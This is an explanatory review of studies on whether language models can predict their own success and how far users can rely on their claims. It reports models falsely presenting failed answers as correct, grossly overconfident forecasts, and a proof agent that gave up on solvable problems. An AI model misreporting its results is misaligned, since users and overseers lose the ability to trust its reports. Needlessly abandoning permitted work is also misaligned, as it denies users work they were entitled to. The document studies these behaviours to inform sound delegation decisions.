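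Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained one set of probes to predict how difficult problems are for students and another to predict a model's own success rate. They used about 4,000 problems from a school mathematics competition, each with a difficulty score based on students' results. For two Qwen2.5-Math models and GPT-OSS-20B, the rank correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.83 to 0.87 for student difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for the model's success rate.

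For GPT-OSS-20B, the correlation with its own success rate fell from 0.58 to 0.40 as its reasoning effort rose from low to high. Some of this drop may come from the measurements, because Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated its success rates from only five attempts per problem. That allowed just six possible values, and a stronger model has more problems tied at the maximum. Noisy success rates can't explain the whole difference between the two kinds of difficulty, though, because the Qwen models made 50 attempts per problem and their correlations were still only 0.64.

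The probes for success predicted GPT-OSS-20B's failures better than the human difficulty scores did. The network therefore holds information about its chances of success that those scores don't capture, though this information could reflect what language models in general find hard. The model also wrote longer reasoning for problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably.

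Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report a much stronger signal in *Stop Before You Fail*. They combined about 120 problems from four mathematics competitions and trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open reasoning models at the last token of the question. The classifiers distinguished problems the model would solve from those it wouldn't with about 98% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

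Zhang and colleagues caution that this may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Predictions based only on which competition a problem came from were 63% to 67% accurate, and those based on visible features of the text, such as length and notation, were 56% to 72% accurate. These controls don't measure difficulty within a competition, where later problems are usually harder. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested only on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that are more alike, accuracy fell to between 70% and 89%. It was 81% to 94% on graduate-level science questions and 77% to 94% on coding problems.

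The 98% figure also comes from small test sets, with at most about 24 problems in each split. Lugoloobi and colleagues used thousands of test problems, and their mathematics-trained probes reached an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.78 for GPT-OSS-20B, a model both studies used. The studies defined success differently, but the larger one is probably a better guide to how well a probe can predict success before the model starts reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also trained classifiers on a very hard exam, and these identified 90% to 100% of the unsolved problems in two other sets. The study doesn't report how many solvable problems the classifiers wrongly flagged in that test, and a classifier that flagged every problem would identify 100% of the unsolved ones.

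Among the problems a model solved, those close to the classifier's dividing line took 1.5 to 2 times as many tokens as those far from it. The classifier's output therefore reflects how much work a problem needs as well as whether the model will solve it. But models also write more on problems that people find hard, so the extra tokens don't show that the classifier detects the model's own limits. Since each model attempted each problem only once, the problems near the line aren't necessarily ones it would sometimes solve and sometimes fail.

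Zhang and colleagues suggest that difficulty is harder to judge from the question alone in coding, so a model has to start work before it can tell. Comparing how often the model used confident and uncertain phrases in the first 2% of its reasoning distinguished the coding problems it solved from those it didn't with 97% to 100% accuracy. This was better than using the model's internal activity before it began reasoning. If this holds up on other coding tasks, a forecast made shortly after starting could be much better than one made from the question alone.

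### Questions on which models disagree

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested whether a model's internal activity holds information that another model's doesn't. They used Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, which are similar in size. To predict whether Llama would answer a question correctly, for example, they trained separate probes on the internal activity of Llama, Qwen and Gemma as each model read the question. The questions came from three factual datasets and two mathematical ones.

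On the full sets of questions, a model's own activity generally predicted its success no better than another model's activity did. Gemma's activity was slightly better at predicting Gemma's success on factual questions, but it was usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models' success, so it may just represent the questions better. Ashuach and colleagues point out that this comparison could hide self-knowledge, because whatever predicts one model's success usually predicts another's. Any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics questions.

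Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes reading a model's own activity now did slightly better than probes reading another model's activity, for every model and question set. When they added the larger Qwen3-32B as another outside source, the advantage for the three original models was 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over the network's layers. On mathematics, a model's own activity gave no advantage, and on one of the two question sets the outside probes were mostly better.

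Even the self-probes did poorly on questions where the models disagreed. Their AUROC can be calculated from the results of Ashuach and colleagues, who also give each advantage as a share of the distance to a perfect score. For factual questions, it was about 0.74 to 0.80 on the full sets but only 0.50 to 0.57 where the models disagreed. Most of what the probes could predict was therefore common to the models.

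Testing only on questions where the two models disagree may exaggerate the advantage of probing a model's own activity. On the full set of questions, a probe that uses Gemma's activity to predict Llama's success learns to treat signs that Gemma will succeed as signs that Llama will too. Where the models disagree, Llama fails whenever Gemma succeeds, which puts this probe at a disadvantage. But this can happen only if Gemma's activity holds information about Gemma's own success. The result is therefore still evidence that models hold some information specific to themselves, though it is hard to say how much.

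Much of the shared signal appears to come from the names and nouns in a question. Ashuach and colleagues reduced the questions to these words and trained new probes on the models' activity as they processed the stripped questions. On the factual sets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probes' advantage over chance. Familiar names are a sign that a question is easy for most models, but some names are more familiar to one model than to others. Consistent with this, the self-advantage on factual questions was absent in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, where Ashuach and colleagues think the model retrieves what it has memorised.

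One study concluded that which facts a model can recall depends partly on the particular model, while the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure, which is available to any model. Ackerman's delegation results showed no such difference between factual and reasoning questions, so models may not use the extra information even when they have it. Neither study tested coding, where remembering how a particular library works resembles factual recall, but finding the cause of a bug is more like mathematics. Model-specific knowledge might therefore help a model predict when it will misremember a library more than when it will fail to find a bug.

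## How far to rely on a model's claim that it can do a task

How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on the stakes. Suppose a user gains G if a model succeeds at a task and loses L if it fails, both compared with not giving it the task at all. If the true success rate is q, handing over the task is worth qG − (1 − q)L on average. This is positive only when

q > L / (G + L).

The threshold is 0.5 if a failure loses as much as a success gains, and 0.9 if it loses nine times as much. The table gives the average result of handing over one task, in units of G.

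| True success rate | Failure costs as much as success brings in | Failure costs nine times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.4 | −6.0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | −4.0 |
| 0.80 | +0.6 | −1.0 |
| 0.90 | +0.8 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +0.9 | +0.5 |

A forecasting error does harm only if the forecast and the true success rate fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The average loss from the wrong decision is then (G + L) times the distance between the true rate and the threshold. When G and L are equal, the loss is small for boundary tasks. If a model solves a task 45% of the time and forecasts 73%, a user who believes the forecast loses 0.1L on average. Relying on the model for tasks it almost always fails does more harm, because each one loses nearly the full L and general optimism inflates forecasts most on those tasks.

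With a threshold of 0.9, a user loses 4 on average by accepting a task that the model solves half of the time. She would accept it only if the model forecast a chance of success above 90%, so a high threshold protects her from moderate overconfidence, but not from a model that is sure of everything. In Kaddour and colleagues' study of software repairs, Gemini 3 Pro's forecasts before attempting the tasks averaged 99%, but it solved 22% of them. A user with this threshold who acted on the forecasts would have accepted nearly every task and lost an average of about 6.8 per task.

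### Nine contracts at a dollar each

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues had each model play a software contractor who received nine offers in a row. Each offer was a Python problem that paid $1 if the model's code passed every test and cost $1 if it didn't. The model estimated its probability of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The whole history stayed in the conversation. The researchers instructed the model to maximise profit and warned it that accepting a contract and then failing was a sign of overconfidence.

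The researchers ran 512 sequences, one for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable problems. Half of all offers were solvable, so a model would make nothing on average if it accepted everything, and nothing if it declined everything. A perfect forecaster would make 50 cents per offer. Reasoning was off, as in the first experiment, but this time the prompt mentioned it, so the forecasts should have reflected it.

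Each model fairly consistently accepted offers when its forecast chance of success was above a certain level and declined the rest, but most accepted too many because their forecasts were too high. At the ninth offer, every model's average forecast was above 50%, even though the model had failed at half the tasks it had seen.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned to decline more often, and their profits rose sharply. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate barely changed, and its profit stayed near zero. More capable models tended to learn better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

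The models that learned became more cautious without becoming much better at ranking the problems. Sonnet 3.5's AUROC didn't improve at all. Caution alone can still raise profit. The average profit per offer is half the difference between the share of solvable problems a model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones. A hypothetical model with an AUROC of 0.76 that accepts 99% of the solvable problems and 90% of the unsolvable ones makes about 4 cents per offer. If it keeps the same ranking but raises its threshold until it accepts 69% of the solvable problems and 31% of the unsolvable ones, it makes 19 cents.

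This works only if the ranking is better than chance, and these problems were easy to rank, since the original models had either all solved or all failed each one. On problems with success rates spread evenly between 40% and 60%, even a forecaster who knew each rate exactly would make only 5 cents per offer on average.

Acceptance rates fell much further than the forecasts did. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion, since a contractor that cared only about average profit would accept any contract with a forecast above 50%. On that explanation, a model that required 75%, for example, would be counting a lost dollar three times as much as a gained one. But a model that was indifferent to risk would also require 75% if it had learned to treat its stated probabilities as 25 points too high, and the choices fit both explanations. Either way, after a few failures, some models' yes-or-no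 answers were a better guide to whether they would succeed than their percentages were.

Models received feedback only on the contracts they accepted. Failures could therefore make an overconfident model more careful, but a model that declined too many contracts would get no feedback showing its mistake. Anything a model learned would be lost in a new conversation, so in practice the user has to keep a record of the results.

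### Correcting forecasts with past results

A user with such a record can adjust the forecasts. This corrects for general optimism and would have prevented the losses in the Gemini example, but it can't distinguish between tasks that received the same forecast. Suppose a model forecasts 95% for two equally common kinds of task, and its true success rate is 98% on one and 40% on the other. The adjusted forecast is 69% for both, so a user with a threshold of 90% will decline all of these tasks, even though the first kind was safe to hand over.

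A user who needs a high success rate also needs a long record of the model's results. To be 95% confident that a model succeeds more than 90% of the time on some kind of task, the user needs to see it succeed 29 times without a failure.

The model may have changed by the time she has seen them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimated how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimate for tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%.

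Each of these increases is a little over one logit. If an agent overestimated its ability by one logit in March and its forecasts stayed the same, they would have been about right in October. A correction fitted in March would then have made them too low. If a success does twice as much good as a failure does harm, handing over a task is worthwhile when its chance of success is above one third. A user relying on the March figures in October would have kept both kinds of task for herself, though both were by then worth handing over.

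OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate the change in ability. A user's own record has the same problem, because people who see an agent improve give it harder work. A correction based on the easier work may then be too generous, so an old correction can be wrong in either direction. A correction can also be wrong because it pools different kinds of work. From August to mid-October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

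METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the moving limit of models' abilities with a *time horizon*, the length of task (measured by how long it takes people) at which a model succeeds half of the time. METR (2026) describes a steady exponential rise in time horizons, and also shows how hard it is to keep a record up to date for long tasks. METR expanded its tests from 170 to 228 tasks, but only 31 of the 228 would take a person eight hours or more. With one attempt at each of those 31 tasks, a measured success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a later METR report (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

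### Whether the model will admit that it failed

L depends partly on whether the user finds out about a failure. If an agent reports that it couldn't fix a bug, she has lost some time, but if it hands over a broken fix without comment, the fix may reach her customers.

In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (September 2026), Feng, Goodman and colleagues tested whether a model keeps admitting failure when further training rewards only success. Their main task was a number puzzle in which the model must combine four numbers, using each once, to reach a target. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model they had already taught to admit when its answer was wrong. They then trained it on the puzzles, rewarding correct answers and ignoring admissions, and repeated this training 20 times with different random seeds.

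The 20 resulting models were about equally good at the puzzles, solving 34% to 49% of them, but the share of failures that they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average was 63%, compared with 68% before this training, and half of the models admitted more than the original had. The training made the rate of admission unpredictable more than it lowered it. Changing only how the computer split up each batch of training examples, which causes tiny differences in rounding, made the rate vary between 19% and 85%.

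These differences affect how far a user can trust an answer when the model reports no failure. Suppose a model solves 42% of the puzzles and never reports a failure when it has succeeded. If it reports 26% of its failures, an answer that comes without such a report is right 49% of the time. If it reports 90%, such an answer is right 88% of the time. The reporting rate also affects which tasks are worth handing over. If a reported failure costs as much as a success earns, and an unreported one costs nine times as much, a task is worth handing over when the chance of success is above 0.64 for the model that reports 90% of its failures, and above 0.87 for the model that reports 26%.

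When the models didn't admit a failure, they either ended without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct. Across the 20 runs, they falsely claimed success in 9% to 28% of failures. Across 19 runs of a larger model, Qwen-7B, the range was 2% to 59%.

A model that doesn't admit a mistake may still have recognised it. In this set-up, admissions did not become more consistent when the researchers inserted a message saying that a checker had found the answer wrong. They did become more frequent and more consistent when the researchers inserted a formatting cue, the blank line that had come before admissions in the training examples.

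Asking for honesty in the prompt isn't dependable either. Feng, Goodman and colleagues told Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to report its failures, without first training it to do so. Across eight separate training runs, admission rates ranged from 6% to 63% on a conservative measure, but the models' ability at the puzzles also varied widely. A training penalty for drifting from the original model on failed answers made admission rates more consistent, but it made small models solve fewer puzzles.

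These are all small models tested on short puzzles, and commercial developers may train their models directly to report honestly. Still, a new version of a model can match the old one's benchmark score but differ greatly in how often it reports its failures. A user can measure this by giving each new version some tasks it is known to fail.

### What experts found when they graded the claims

Some claims of success are wrong in ways that a correctness check doesn't catch. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini Deep Think model, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's verifier, which judges each proof in ordinary language, passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded those answers, as Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics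 Discovery with Gemini*.

Twelve of the answers were too ambiguous to grade. Of the other 200, 137 (68.5%) had fundamental flaws. The remaining 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them (6.5% of the 200) answered the question Erdős meant to ask. The other 50 answered a different reading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Eight of the 13 problems already had solutions in the literature, which left five answers that seemed to be new.

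The low yield came partly from how rarely the agent succeeded. Even if the verifier missed no meaningful solutions, so that those 13 were the only ones among all 700 answers, it passed 199 of the other 687, or 29%. Because good answers were so rare, the bad ones it passed outnumbered them 15 to 1. If the agent had solved half of the problems, a verifier with the same error rates would have been right about 78% of the time when it passed an answer. A model's claims of success are therefore less reliable on very hard tasks, even if it checks its work just as carefully.

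If 6.5% of the claims yield a solution, checking all of them is justified only when a solution is worth more than about 15 expert checks. These checks took a lot of work. The longest and hardest part was finding out whether the problem had already been solved and whether the model's solution addressed the intended problem, and this work reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five. *Bolzano*, a more recent system, has the same bottleneck on a larger scale, because people still have to assess the results of its 3,800 automated attempts at open problems (*Bolzano*, 2026).

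The 6.5% describes one system in one week, and the limit of what models can do in mathematics has risen a lot since. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI released its model Astra's results on ten open problems, before releasing the model itself. All ten came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

### Tests and repeated attempts

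Nobody has to rely on a model's confidence in a proof written in Lean, because Lean checks the proof. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, chosen for interest and difficulty. A problem counts as solved only if the AI proves or disproves the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. A false claim here costs the user only the budget, so at this success rate, trying a problem makes sense if a solution is worth more than about $10,000.

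Feng, Trinh and colleagues point out that Lean can't check whether the formal statement captures the question someone cares about. A person still has to do that, preferably before the attempt.

Most work has only weaker tests, which some wrong results pass. If a share f of wrong results pass, and every right result does, the probability that a passing result is right is

q / (q + (1 − q)f).

Suppose a user's tests pass every correct result and one in ten wrong ones. If the model solves a task half of the time, a result that passes is right 91% of the time, just enough to meet a threshold of 90%, but this falls to 53% if the model solves the task only a tenth of the time. So even a user who knows how reliable her tests are needs a rough idea of the model's success rate on the task.

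Letting the model retry until something passes makes a passing result more likely to appear, but it doesn't change these percentages, so that result is no more likely to be right. If the test catches every mistake, though, retrying is very useful, especially near the boundary. Four attempts raise a 50% chance of success to 94%, but a 5% chance only to 19%. A task near the boundary can therefore be one of the best to give the model when there is a reliable test, even if it would be reckless to hand it over unchecked.

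Checks that the model runs itself are much weaker. Cuadron and Gupta's results imply that f is close to 1 for an agent's own tests. Kaddour and colleagues found that neither a prompt to look for bugs nor agreement between three models reliably predicted success. Agreement between repeated attempts by one model can also mislead, because the model may make the same mistake every time.

### When a model doubts itself

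Models can also give up on tasks they can do. Aristotle, an agent from the company Harmonic that writes proofs in Lean, solved eight problems from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of open questions in group theory. *On Some Problems from the Kourovka Notebook* (2026) reports that the agent's users repeatedly had to overcome its "propensity to give up on open problems". Mathematicians had picked problems that looked approachable, and their judgement proved more accurate than the agent's. When a computer can check the result, a failed attempt wastes little more than computing time, so a user has little reason to accept a refusal. Like the contracts that models declined, refused tasks are missing from any record of results, so a user will discover that a model gives up too easily only if she sometimes insists that it try.

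*Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) examines a related problem, an agent's doubts about its finished work. In its example, an agent reaches a sound conclusion about a security flaw and then judges, after a misleading warning, that its reasoning was probably defective. Agolli argues that even if the agent's self-assessments are usually right, this is little evidence that it should withdraw the conclusion, because cases where the two conflict are selected for that conflict.

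Suppose an agent produces 100 results, of which 90 are right. Its self-assessment approves 85 of the right results and rejects five, and it approves five of the wrong results and rejects five. The self-assessment is correct 90 times out of 100, but half of its rejections are mistaken. A user who discards all ten rejected results loses five right ones. It is better to have someone check the ten, as Agolli also recommends, because a negative self-assessment can be a good reason to look again but does not prove that a result is wrong.

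Agolli also warns against rewarding an agent when its conclusions and self-assessments agree. The agent might reason better, or it might just learn to approve whatever it concludes, and the amount of agreement would not show which had happened.

### Predictions from other models' results

Users often have no record of how well a model does on tasks like theirs, but other people may have results for other models on similar tasks, and these can help predict how it will do. In *Strangers to Themselves*, other models' accuracy in each exam subject predicted a model's accuracy much better than the model's own predictions did.

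*Agent Psychometrics* uses such results to predict whether a coding agent will solve a particular task. It builds on item response theory, the family of test-design methods that the logistic curve comes from. In these methods, success depends on ability minus difficulty. The paper estimates difficulty partly from features of the task, such as the problem description, surrounding code, reference solution and tests. It also splits an agent's ability into one part for the language model and another for the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages its steps.

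If the model's ability and the scaffold's contribution add together, a model with an ability of 1 in a scaffold worth 0.5 has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task with a difficulty of 1.5. In a better scaffold, worth 1, its chance is 62%. The method can therefore predict how an untested combination of model and scaffold will perform, as long as each has been tested in other combinations. According to the paper, these predictions are accurate, and so are predictions for benchmarks left out of the data.

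This approach also makes it easier to update predictions when a new model appears. The difficulty of each task stays the same, so the user needs to estimate only one new number, the model's ability. Fifty tasks near the limit of that ability would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.3 logits, much less than the gain that OpenAI's agents appear to have made in seven months. Tasks that the model always solves or always fails would add almost nothing to the estimate.

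The method has limits for someone about to delegate a job. It is meant mainly for people who build benchmarks, and it uses a reference solution and a full set of tests, which rarely exist before the work is done. A single ability score also can't capture a model's particular strengths, such as knowing one software library unusually well. The model's own forecast might supply some of that information, as gpt-oss-120b's forecasts did when they ranked mathematics problems better than the official difficulty tiers. A user can check this on tasks with known results by testing whether the outside prediction and the model's forecast together predict success better than the outside prediction alone.
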